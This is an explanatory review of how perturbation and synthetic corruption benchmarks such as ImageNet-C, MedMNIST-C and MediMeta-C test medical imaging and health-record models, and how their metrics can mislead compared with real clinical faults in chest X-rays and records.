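# Clinically realistic perturbation benchmarks for medical imaging and health record models, compared with synthetic corruption sweeps

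## What a perturbation benchmark measures in clinical data

A perturbation benchmark alters a predictive model's input data in a controlled way and measures how much worse the predictions become. The method comes from computer vision, where researchers add blur, fog and speckle to photographs and count the mistakes image classifiers make. Medical researchers have adopted it because hospital data can be much messier than the clean test sets on which models score well.

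A chest X-ray classifier estimates the probability that a radiograph shows pneumonia. Suppose a radiographer uses a mobile machine to image a patient who is too ill to leave the ward, and sets the exposure too low. Too little radiation reaches the detector, so the image is grainy, and the grain hides the faint shadow of an early pneumonia. Health record models can face a similar problem when data arrive late. Suppose a model reads an intensive care patient's electronic health record (EHR) every hour to estimate the probability that the patient will die in hospital. A nurse draws blood at 6 a.m. and the laboratory finds a dangerous value, but the result doesn't enter the record until 11 a.m. For those five hours, the model uses older, healthier values.

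Nobody attacked either model, and neither has a bug in its code. Most medical benchmarks apply noise, blur and contrast changes to every image at five strengths, rather than directly reproducing faults of this kind. The value of such tests therefore depends on whether a model that withstands computed damage also withstands the damage that hospitals produce.

### Perturbation, corruption and distribution shift

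A perturbation is any controlled change that a tester makes to an input in order to see how the model's output responds. When the change degrades the data, and nobody has tuned it to fool one particular model, it is a corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the aim of a corruption test into a formula:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

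Here $f$ is the model, $x$ an input whose correct answer is $y$, $\mathcal{D}$ the ordinary test data and $C$ a set of corruptions. In words: draw a corruption $c$ from the set, with a probability close to its frequency in the real world, damage the inputs with it, and see how often the model still gives the right answer. The average over many draws is the model's corruption robustness. (Hendrycks and Dietterich keep the word "perturbation" for slight changes, under which they count how often the answer flips. The wider sense suits medicine better, since deleting a blood test from a record is hardly slight.)

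Using the formula requires knowing which corruptions occur and how often. ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built on this idea, applies 15 types of corruption to a large public collection of labelled photographs and weights them equally in its summary score. Equal weights may be a fair default for photographs from anywhere, but a radiology department's machines have their own faults, and these don't include snow, which is one of the 15 types.

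The formula also holds $y$ fixed, which causes a problem in medicine. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes common corruptions as changes to an image's appearance that leave its semantic content alone, as when fog is added to a photo of a dog. But a small pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, may appear on a radiograph only as a hairline, and enough blur erases it. The label is still true because the patient still has the pneumothorax, but no human or model could recover it from the image. A benchmark that counts this as a model error is measuring how much information the perturbation destroyed. Label preservation therefore requires that the correct answer stay correct and that it can still be determined from the perturbed input.

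The problem takes a different form in health records. Suppose a tester triples a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and changes nothing else. The recorded outcome is still that the patient went home alive, but the altered record describes a sicker person, so a model that raises its risk estimate is arguably correct.

Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* gives the example of a model trained to detect canine lymphoma on samples from a referral centre and then used in rural practices, where disease prevalence, equipment, staff and image capture may all differ. A corruption produces one known kind of shift, whereas in practice several kinds tend to occur together.

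### How corruption tests differ from adversarial attacks and external validation

Papers on machine learning in healthcare use "robustness" in eight distinct senses, according to *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025), which covered 274 papers. The reviewers counted these senses across 526 combinations of specialty, model type, data type and concept. Altered inputs came up most often, in 142 of the 526. The reviewers listed missing data, adversarial attacks and performance on external data as separate concepts, although researchers may call any of them "robustness" in an abstract.

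An adversarial attack is a deliberate search. The attacker looks for the change, within some small budget, that does the most harm to one specific model. In the notation above, the quantity of interest becomes

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the added change and $b$ caps its size. This is a worst case, while corruption robustness is an average over damage that takes no account of which model is reading. Success on one does not carry over to the other: *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) presents evidence that hardening a network against adversarial changes does not imply any gain against common corruptions. Adversarial testing in medicine also leans heavily towards pictures. Balendran and colleagues report that about 90% of it concerned deep learning models trained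 on images, and they found a single study that attacked clinical notes, by swapping medical concepts, replacing words and removing adverbs. An underexposed film has no attacker behind it, so the average case is the natural one to ask about, provided that the average runs over the right faults.

External validation does not alter the data. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, define it as an evaluation on patients from a target population who differ from the development data in location, time period or setting. It is realistic because the patients and their data are real, but it makes it hard to tell why performance drops. If a chest X-ray model does worse at a second hospital, the cause may be the scanner, the mix of diseases, the way radiologists there label images, or several of these together.

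A model's performance may also drop for reasons outside the image. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) grouped patients by how probable the disease was before the X-ray, given their clinical context. Models tended to do worse among patients with a high prior probability. Performance also fell when the researchers matched and reweighted patients so that context no longer correlated with the diagnosis. Neither analysis altered the images. A perturbation test holds the patient fixed and alters one thing, so any change in the output has a known cause. However, the alteration is an imitation, and the result is only as useful as the imitation is realistic.

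### What the two kinds of model read

A digital chest X-ray is normally sent as a DICOM file, the international standard format for medical images. The file contains a grid of several million numbers, each recording the brightness of one point, usually in thousands of shades of grey. Brightness depends on how much radiation passed through the body at that point and on how the manufacturer's software then processed the image. The file also has a header of labelled fields, which can include the patient's identifier, the date, the beam direction, the make of the machine and the exposure settings.

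Most classifiers use only the grid and not the header, so they have no record of whether the exposure was low. Software shrinks the grid, often to a few hundred points on each side, and rescales the brightness to a standard range. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) is one attempt to gain speed from smaller images without losing accuracy. A neural network then passes the grid through layers of filters. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones respond to larger patterns, and the last layer turns the result into a probability for each finding. Shrinking averages neighbouring points, which removes some of the grain, so noise that a tester adds to the small image is harsher than the same noise added to the original.

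A health record has no such natural shape. MIMIC-IV, a public research database that Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, shows what is in one. It holds 431,231 hospital stays by 180,733 patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, and risk models such as the one in *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data* draw on it. Four kinds of content matter most here:

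- Timed measurements: laboratory values throughout the stay, and frequent vital signs only while the patient is in intensive care.
- Orders, which give the date and time at which a clinician asked for an X-ray, a drug or a diet, with little detail about the order itself.
- Diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases, in its ninth or tenth revision. Trained staff assign them after reading the signed notes, up to 39 for one stay, mainly so that the hospital can bill.
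- Notes in free text, which in MIMIC-IV means discharge summaries and radiology reports.

To make a prediction from a health record, a developer first picks a moment, such as 24 hours after admission, and should discard everything added to the record later. The developer puts the rest into a table with a row for each hour and a column for each variable. Most cells are empty because clinicians don't measure every variable every hour. The developer fills them with the last known value or a typical one, and may mark which ones were empty, because the absence of a test can be a clue to the patient's condition. Codes become yes-or-no entries, and a language model may convert the notes into numbers. A regression, a set of decision trees or a neural network then produces the probability. Each of these steps can hide a fault in the data or make it worse.

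### The metrics, with one example

A real case from Van Calster and colleagues is a good introduction to the measures. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 other women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, which is commonly recommended for this model, the women divided as follows.

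| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Model says high risk (10% or more) | 414 | 164 |
| Model says low risk (under 10%) | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, about 80%.

AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. It needs no threshold. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, and ADNEX reached 0.91. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed rate of disease. ADNEX's probabilities were too low. The study observed 434 cancers, 23% more than the roughly 353 that the model's probabilities added up to.

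A perturbation can harm a model's calibration without changing how it ranks patients, and the AUROC measures only ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman could then reach the 10% threshold, so sensitivity would drop to zero and balanced accuracy to 50%. A corruption that lowered every pneumonia probability in the same way would also leave the AUROC unchanged if the tester applied it to the whole test set. If it affected only one film in ten, as on a real ward, some damaged films of sick patients would rank below clean films of healthy ones, and the AUROC would fall.

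Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it weights sensitivity and specificity equally, whereas a 10% threshold implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary major operation. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the ADNEX probabilities, calibration improved, but balanced accuracy and related summary measures got markedly worse, except for the diagnostic odds ratio. By the same arithmetic, a corruption that pulls probabilities down could raise a model's balanced accuracy while making it more dangerous.

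### Data quality in health records

People who reuse hospital records had terms for data faults well before anyone built perturbation benchmarks from those records. The most common scheme, from Kahn and colleagues' *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework* (2016), merges earlier ones into three categories: conformance (values obey the agreed format), completeness (values are present), and plausibility (values could be true).

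Wieland-Jorna, Verheij and colleagues (2024), in *Reusing routine electronic health record data for nationwide COVID-19 surveillance*, applied the scheme to Dutch nursing homes. A date that does not follow the requested day-month-year pattern fails on conformance. A record in which a resident dies and then recovers two weeks later fails on plausibility. *Developing Standards for Improving Measurement and Reporting of Data Quality* lists searching for records with no date of birth as a completeness check. Real faults are often less tidy. One software supplier in the Dutch project entered individual locations in the column for "nursing home organisation", and the December 2020 data appeared to cover 64 organisations. Only 35 remained after cleaning.

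The Dutch team added a fourth category, timeliness, which they measured as the delay between when data are created in care and when researchers interpret them. There is less agreement on this category. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* notes that there is no consensus on how to evaluate data quality, and some of the rival schemes it lists include timeliness or "currency". In practice, data quality checks mostly cover the older categories. Of the 26 studies that Penev, Buchanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*, 21 assessed completeness, 18 conformance and 16 plausibility, while 7 assessed whether data were current. Ozonze, Scott and Hopgood (2023), in *Automating Electronic Health Record Data Quality Assessment*, found that 15 of 23 automated checking programs examine completeness and 12 examine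 the conformance of values.

A benchmark designer can use these categories to choose what to corrupt, for example by deleting birth dates, scrambling formats, or putting the discharge before the admission. But the categories don't cover delays like that of the late blood test. Once the laboratory has filed the result, it is present, correctly formatted and plausible, so a check the next day would pass it. MIMIC-IV has a related gap. Doctors usually see interim results from microbiology cultures, but, as Johnson and colleagues explain, the database stores only the final interpretation. Unless a record keeps both the time the nurse drew the blood and the time each result became readable, nobody can tell afterwards that the model had no result to read for five hours.

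## How a synthetic corruption sweep works on medical images

A synthetic corruption sweep applies a fixed list of computed corruptions to a test set, each at several strengths, and averages the loss of performance. The medical versions follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich designed for classifiers of everyday photographs. Medical researchers have changed the list of corruptions more than the rest of the procedure.

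### The ImageNet-C procedure

The tester starts with a trained model and a clean, labelled test set, and records the model's error rate on it. A program then damages every image in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

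Each of these corruptions imitates something that can happen to a photograph. Gaussian noise appears in low light, bit errors produce impulse noise (stray pixels of the wrong colour), and frost forms on a cold lens. Each corruption has five severity levels, so the model has to classify 75 damaged copies of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the levels, numbered 1 to 5, as running "from negligible to pulverizing".

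The raw error rates are hard to compare, because fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a baseline model, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For a model $f$ and a corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ standing for the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

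The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the mean of the 15 corruption errors. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so a model that makes as many mistakes as AlexNet scores 100, and lower scores are better.

A good mCE can come from robustness or simply from being a better classifier. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtract each model's clean error before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

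ResNet-50, a much deeper network than AlexNet, misclassifies 23.9% of clean photographs, while AlexNet misclassifies 43.5%. ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0, which means that damage to the photographs raises its error rate slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. Its mCE of 76.7 looks like a large gain in robustness because ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on all photographs, including damaged ones.

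Developers are not supposed to train models on the 15 corruptions, because a model trained on them will look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

### Snow on a chest X-ray

ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C for smaller changes, turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames. In most sequences, each frame differs slightly from the one before, and the tester measures the flip probability, which is the share of neighbouring frame pairs where the model's answer changes.

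*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same design for medical images. Its Robust-Benchmark applies 14 perturbations to images of skin lesions, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. The perturbations include snow and spatter, although an X-ray detector has no lens that could be spattered.

The chest X-ray model, CheXNet, had a flip probability of 38.09%, against 9.52% for the skin model and 12.36% for the retina model. Xu and colleagues give 38.09% as CheXNet's overall figure in their results table, but in the text they attach it to one perturbation, a change of scale. The comparison is not quite fair to CheXNet because it gives 14 answers about every X-ray, and the formula, read literally, counts a change in any one of them as a flip.

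The researchers then retrained the models on adversarial images, and the flip probabilities fell to 0.3% for CheXNet and 0.0% for the other two. Flip probability doesn't take the correct answer into account, so a model that gives every image the same answer would score 0.0%. The low figures are therefore encouraging only if there is evidence that the retrained models can still tell sick patients from healthy ones. Xu and colleagues do report accuracy after retraining, but on adversarial images rather than the benchmark's images.

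One of their findings suggests that results from photographs may not carry over to medical images. On the skin images, deeper versions of ResNet flipped more often, with the 152-layer version having about four times the flip probability of the 50-layer version. On photographs, Hendrycks and Dietterich had found that larger ResNets tended to be steadier. This compares one small medical dataset with a very large photographic one, so it's weak evidence about medical images in general, but it is a reason not to choose a network for a hospital by its rank on ImageNet-C.

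### Corruptions chosen for each kind of image

A corruption sweep suits medical images better when it replaces generic corruptions such as snow with artefacts that occur in each kind of image. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) does this for 12 public datasets covering nine imaging modalities, with a separate list of common artefacts for each modality drawn from the literature. The list for blood-cell microscopy includes air bubbles and stain deposits. The list for skin images includes the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves and the characters that a camera prints over the picture. The images are 224 × 224 pixels.

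For chest X-rays the list is as follows.

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Digital | JPEG compression, pixelation |
| Noise | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot |
| Blur | Gaussian |
| Colour | brightness up, brightness down, contrast up, contrast down |
| Task-specific | gamma correction up, gamma correction down |

Gamma correction makes the middle greys lighter or darker while leaving pure black and pure white unchanged. With each direction counted as a separate corruption, the list has 13 entries, and applying each one at five severity levels produces 65 damaged copies of the test set.

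The corruptions for chest X-rays are less specific to medicine than those for skin or blood images. Of the 13, only gamma correction is not among ImageNet-C's 15 main corruptions or its four extra ones. Di Salvo and colleagues use the same 13 for three datasets of abdominal CT slices, on the reasonable ground that both techniques use X-rays. But a chest X-ray is a single projection, while a CT scanner computes its slices from many, so their typical faults differ. All 13 corruptions are also applied to the finished image, whereas a wrong exposure affects the signal before the manufacturer's software processes it, so simulating one requires other methods.

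Still, the list improves on the 2021 benchmark, because every item on it could plausibly happen to a digital radiograph, if only because someone compressed the file or the viewing software rescaled it.

### What the averages hide

MedMNIST-C replaces the ordinary error rate with the balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy. Several of the datasets have a dominant class, and a model could otherwise score well by always choosing it. The rest follows ImageNet-C, with AlexNet again as the baseline:

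$$\mathrm{BE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \mathrm{BE}_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \mathrm{BE}_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{rBE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(\mathrm{BE}_{s,c}^f - \mathrm{BE}_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(\mathrm{BE}_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - \mathrm{BE}_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

Balanced error (BE) measures a model's error on corrupted images, and relative balanced error (rBE) measures how much the corruption raises the model's error. Di Salvo and colleagues compute both for each corruption, then average across corruptions.

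Di Salvo and colleagues trained five networks on the clean images and tested them on the damaged ones. Four are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. The fifth, ViT-B, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over all 12 datasets. The "points lost" and the ratio beside them are calculated from the published accuracies, and the last column is their published rBE.

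| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost | Points lost as % of AlexNet's | Published rBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 | 100 | 100.0 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 | 122 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 | 129 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 92 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 | 44 | 59.9 |

The last two columns disagree, sometimes by a wide margin. ResNet50 lost 19.2 points and AlexNet lost 15.8, a difference of about 22%, but ResNet50's published rBE implies that it lost 66% more. The figures differ because the published rBE is the average of the ratios for each corruption, while 122 is the ratio of the average losses.

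The average of the ratios can differ greatly from the ratio of the averages, as an invented example with only two corruptions shows. AlexNet loses 30 points to noise and 1 point to JPEG compression, and a rival loses 24 to noise and 4 to JPEG. The rival loses less on average, 14 points against 15.5, so the ratio of the averages is about 0.9, or 90 on the benchmark's scale. But its separate ratios are 0.8 and 4.0, which average 2.4, or 240. The rival's small weakness on JPEG outweighs its larger advantage on noise because the formula divides by AlexNet's loss, which is only 1 point for JPEG.

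The other four networks all have a published rBE above the simple ratio, presumably because they compared worst with AlexNet on corruptions or datasets where AlexNet lost little. Some of the conclusions depend on this difference between the two measures. Di Salvo and colleagues describe VGG16 as having a severe performance drop, although it lost fewer points on average than AlexNet. They call ResNet50 the least robust network, although DenseNet121 lost more.

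Both calculations are valid. Averaging the ratios stops one very destructive corruption from dominating the score, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich normalised. They remark that "any baseline will do", and that is fairly safe for the plain corruption error, since a baseline's total error is seldom close to zero. But the relative error divides by a difference that can be close to zero, so the choice of baseline can matter a great deal. A hospital choosing between networks would learn more from the points each one loses on each corruption than from a comparison with AlexNet, which it won't be using.

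ViT-B did best on either calculation, losing 6.9 points while every convolutional network lost at least 14. Its advantage was largest on noise, where it made half as many balanced errors as AlexNet. ResNet-50's poor result is harder to interpret. Di Salvo and colleagues note that it contradicts the ImageNet-C results, and suggest that the smaller training sets may be responsible. The contradiction is strongest for total error, because on the relative measure ResNet-50 was already slightly worse than AlexNet on photographs.

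### Training on the test

A developer who knows the list of corruptions can train on it. Data augmentation, a standard technique, randomly alters training images so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. Di Salvo and colleagues tried this with their own corruptions. They either left each training image unchanged or applied one corruption from that dataset's list, at a random severity between 1 and 5. They trained a small network, ResNet18, on these images and measured its AUROC on the corrupted test sets.

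Augmentation raised the network's average score over the 12 datasets by 9.2 points, from 84.1 out of 100. On the larger of the two chest X-ray datasets, which has 78,468 training images, the AUROC rose from 66.2 to 76.3.

But this network had trained on every corruption in the test. Di Salvo and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test that held out one whole category at a time. The network tested on noise, for example, had trained on digital, blur, colour and task-specific corruptions. The average gain fell to 4.0 points. They also tried RandAugment, a generic method that picks from a set of ordinary image changes and uses no medical knowledge, and it gained 3.9 points.

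| Training method | Average AUROC gain on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| The tested corruptions themselves | 9.2 |
| MedMNIST-C corruptions, tested category held out | 4.0 |
| RandAugment | 3.9 |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images and labels) | 2.7 |
| CutMix (swaps patches between images) | 1.0 |

More than half of the 9.2-point gain came from training on the corruptions used in the test. The rest came from the general benefit of training on varied images, which the medically chosen corruptions and the generic ones provided almost equally on average. The held-out version beat RandAugment on five datasets, tied on one and lost on six.

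A fairer comparison might have favoured the medical list slightly more. RandAugment includes changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness, so it gave the model practice on transformations similar to some of the tested corruptions, while the held-out version excluded the whole category. Di Salvo and colleagues also read the 9.2 differently, as a sign of how much targeted training can help when the developer knows which corruptions to expect. That reading is sensible if the list matches the faults in the hospital where the model will be used; otherwise, the developer should expect something nearer 4.

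In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) retrained ten networks on chest X-rays of children, replacing between 20% and 100% of the training images with perturbed ones. They used Gaussian noise and blur at ImageNet-C's lowest severity, along with changes of contrast, rotation and tilt. The retrained classifiers made significantly fewer errors than the originals on perturbed test images and about as many on clean ones. In the main experiment, however, each classifier's perturbed test images had the same type of perturbation as its training images. Earlier work that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite found that training a network on one kind of blur did not protect it against other kinds.

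(Chuah and colleagues did improve on the usual sweep in one respect. They perturbed only a share of the test images, in steps of 20%, and drew 200 different test sets for each share. A hospital's films are also a mixture of good and bad ones.)

### Vision-language models and MediMeta-C

Vision-language models, which take images and text together, prompted a new round of sweeps. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) introduced MediMeta-C to test them. It applies seven corruptions (Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation) at five severities to five datasets. The researchers criticise MedMNIST-C for its low-resolution data and its modality-specific corruptions. They describe their own images as high-resolution, and they return to one generic list of corruptions for everything from blood cells to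 mammograms.

The baseline is CLIP, a general model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Models of this type can classify an X-ray without training for the task by comparing it with a short description of each possible diagnosis and choosing the closest match. Imam and colleagues tested three medical models of this type and a fourth, RobustMedCLIP, which they tuned on 10% of the clean training images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two sets of chest X-rays.

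| Model | MediMeta: clean | MediMeta: corrupted | mCE | PneumoniaMNIST: clean | PneumoniaMNIST: corrupted | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.5 | 37.0 | 100.0 | 56.3 | 48.0 | 100.0 |
| MedCLIP | 41.0 | 38.7 | 97.3 | 80.1 | 53.4 | 89.7 |
| BioMedCLIP | 37.5 | 38.0 | 98.4 | 52.6 | 41.2 | 114.7 |
| UniMedCLIP | 37.5 | 38.6 | 97.5 | 37.7 | 45.9 | 107.0 |
| RobustMedCLIP | 60.9 | 50.8 | 78.0 | 87.0 | 68.0 | 61.0 |

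On the MediMeta films, three of the five models score exactly 37.5% on clean images, and corruption hardly changes their scores. Chuah and colleagues report that 62.5% of the 624 test films in PneumoniaMNIST show pneumonia, so a model that calls every film normal is right 37.5% of the time. MediMeta's chest test set also has 624 films. It splits pneumonia into bacterial and viral, but this makes no difference to the score of a model that never chooses either. The three models were almost certainly giving nearly every film the same answer before corruption. Their stable scores don't show robustness because they had no diagnostic skill to lose, and an mCE close to 100 means only that they were about as bad as CLIP.

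On the breast ultrasound dataset, UniMedCLIP's accuracy was 73.08% on the clean images and under each of the seven corruptions, which again suggests that it gave the same answer for every patient. It also had the best mCE of the five models on that dataset, at 64.7.

The opposite happened with MedCLIP on PneumoniaMNIST. Its accuracy is 80.1% on clean images and falls by almost 27 points under corruption, while CLIP's falls by about 8. MedCLIP still gets the better mCE because it makes fewer mistakes in total. Imam and colleagues report a clean error beside the mCE and give all the accuracies in their appendix, so a careful reader can find these problems, but someone who looked only at a ranking by mCE would miss them.

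Averaging over corruptions hides as much as averaging over severities. RobustMedCLIP's 68.0% average on corrupted PneumoniaMNIST films includes 88.1% under changed brightness, slightly better than on clean films, and 37.8% under impulse noise, about what it would score by labelling every patient healthy. A developer needs the separate scores to see that noise is the problem to address. RobustMedCLIP's lead over the other models is also weak evidence of robustness itself, because few-shot tuning on the task had already raised its accuracy on clean films.

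Imam and colleagues report MedMNIST-C results for chest X-rays with motion blur and zoom blur, but neither is on Di Salvo and colleagues' list of corruptions for chest X-rays. "MedMNIST-C" scores in two papers can therefore come from different tests, even when the X-rays are the same.

Researchers still use MediMeta-C, and not only to test diagnosis. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) asked 16 vision-language models to rate the quality of its images from 1 to 5. A model that did this reliably might alert a radiographer to repeat a bad film. Pixelation lowered the ratings by 20.58% on average, while changes in brightness lowered them by only 0.81%. Two models rated mammograms about 31% higher after the program had added impulse noise, a failure that a benchmark based only on diagnosis would not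 have revealed. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the models may have mistaken stray bright pixels for clinical features such as calcifications, the small mineral deposits that radiologists look for in a mammogram.

### Why researchers keep using sweeps

Sweeps are cheap because they need no new patients or labels and run on hardware that the laboratory already owns. A tester can generate 65 damaged copies of a test set in an afternoon, using software that comes with *MedMNIST-C*. *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (2026), a paper mainly about the internal geometry of neural networks, applies the package's standard corruptions and severities to blood-cell images and describes them in one sentence, and anyone with the package can repeat the test.

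Synthetic sweeps also isolate causes, which external validation can't do. They can produce thousands of examples of a fault that a department sees once a month, which is useful when the fault is dangerous.

Large failures found in this way deserve attention even if the corruption is crude. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), the medical model MedGemma dropped from 65.4% to 22.3% on visual grounding, the task of marking where in an image a described finding lies. It lost only 3.1 points on ordinary questions about images, a difference that would matter to a developer who planned to use it for both tasks.

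A sweep gives no reason to think that its mix of corruptions resembles the damage in a hospital's images. It usually applies corruptions one at a time, though a mobile X-ray of a restless patient may be noisy, blurred and badly positioned at the same time. Severity levels also aren't equivalent across corruptions. *MedFM-Robust* reports that motion blur and Gaussian blur lowered the models' accuracy by about 8 points on questions about images, while medical perturbations such as X-ray artefacts had a moderate effect. Blur may be more harmful, or it may have been applied at a higher severity, and the accuracy figures alone can't settle which.

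At the strongest severities, the original label may also no longer fit the corrupted image, especially if the image is small. A blur with a fixed radius in pixels covers eight times as much of the width of a 28-pixel image as of a 224-pixel one, so a "mild" setting that suits photographs can erase much of a small chest X-ray. Chuah and colleagues used 28-pixel X-rays.

Authors sometimes overlook these limits when they describe their results. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) describes noise, blur, brightness and contrast shifts, JPEG compression and cutout as "realistic corruptions". Cutout, which deletes a patch of the image, began as a way to train networks on photographs. *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* (2026) uses MedMNIST-C to measure robustness to changes of scanner, stain batch or illumination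 on 28 × 28 pixel images, without using a second scanner. Results on computed corruptions may predict how a model handles a real change of equipment, but testing this requires images from both machines.

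## How real chest X-rays degrade and how the faults are simulated

A synthetic corruption sweep alters finished images, but many faults in chest X-rays arise earlier, when the radiographer positions the patient, chooses an exposure and times the shot to the patient's breathing. Faults that arise later are easy to imitate on a finished image, but these early faults are much harder to imitate and are more often the reason a digital X-ray is discarded.

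### From the patient to the model

When a patient in intensive care is too ill to stand, the radiographer slides a detector behind his back and aims a mobile X-ray machine at his chest. The beam passes from front to back, which produces an anterior-posterior (AP) film. A patient who can stand faces the detector, so the beam passes from back to front and produces a posterior-anterior (PA) film. The patient in intensive care may also slump to one side, be unable to hold a deep breath, and have wires and tubes across his chest. The table lists what can go wrong before a classifier receives the film.

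| Step | Fault | How it looks | Usual computed substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning and breath | Turned patient, shallow breath, lung outside the field | Shifted heart, dense and crowded lung bases, missing lung tip | Rotation or shift of the finished image, or nothing |
| Tube settings | Too few photons, or a long exposure of a moving patient | Grain, worst in dense regions; blurred heart and diaphragm | Gaussian noise, brightness; motion blur of the whole image |
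| Scatter and grid | Stray photons reach the detector, or the grid is tilted | Haze; one side paler; fine stripes | Lower contrast |
| Detector | Electronic noise, dead pixels, traces of the last image | Static, specks, faint bands | Gaussian and impulse noise |
| Manufacturer's processing | Wrong setting for the body part, too much sharpening or smoothing | Harsh edges or waxy texture | Gamma, contrast |
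| Display window | Wrong range of greys | Solid black lungs or a solid white heart | Brightness, contrast |
| Compression | Too strong | Blocks, smeared detail | JPEG compression |
| Resizing | Too small | Hairlines vanish | Pixelation |

The substitutes in the last three rows are good. A display window maps the thousands of grey levels the X-ray detector records onto the few hundred a screen shows, and changing brightness or contrast has much the same effect. JPEG compression can be applied directly, at a sensible strength. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), which tests methods for detecting artificially generated X-rays rather than diagnosis, uses JPEG quality settings from 95 down to 50. It also shrinks 256-pixel images to 192, 128 or 64 pixels and enlarges them again.

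The substitutes further up the table are less realistic. A grid is a sheet of thin lead strips that absorbs photons scattered by the body. Without one, these photons add haze to the image, especially behind the heart and spine. Simulating this by lowering the contrast of the whole image spreads the loss evenly. Computed motion blur likewise smears the whole image in one direction, although in a breathing patient the diaphragm may move while the collarbones stay still. The usual lists of synthetic corruptions have no substitute for some detector faults. For example, *Image Reject Patterns in Computed Radiography*, an audit from Ghana, shows a chest film with faint dark bands across the lungs, probably because the machine had not fully erased the previous exposure from its reusable plate.

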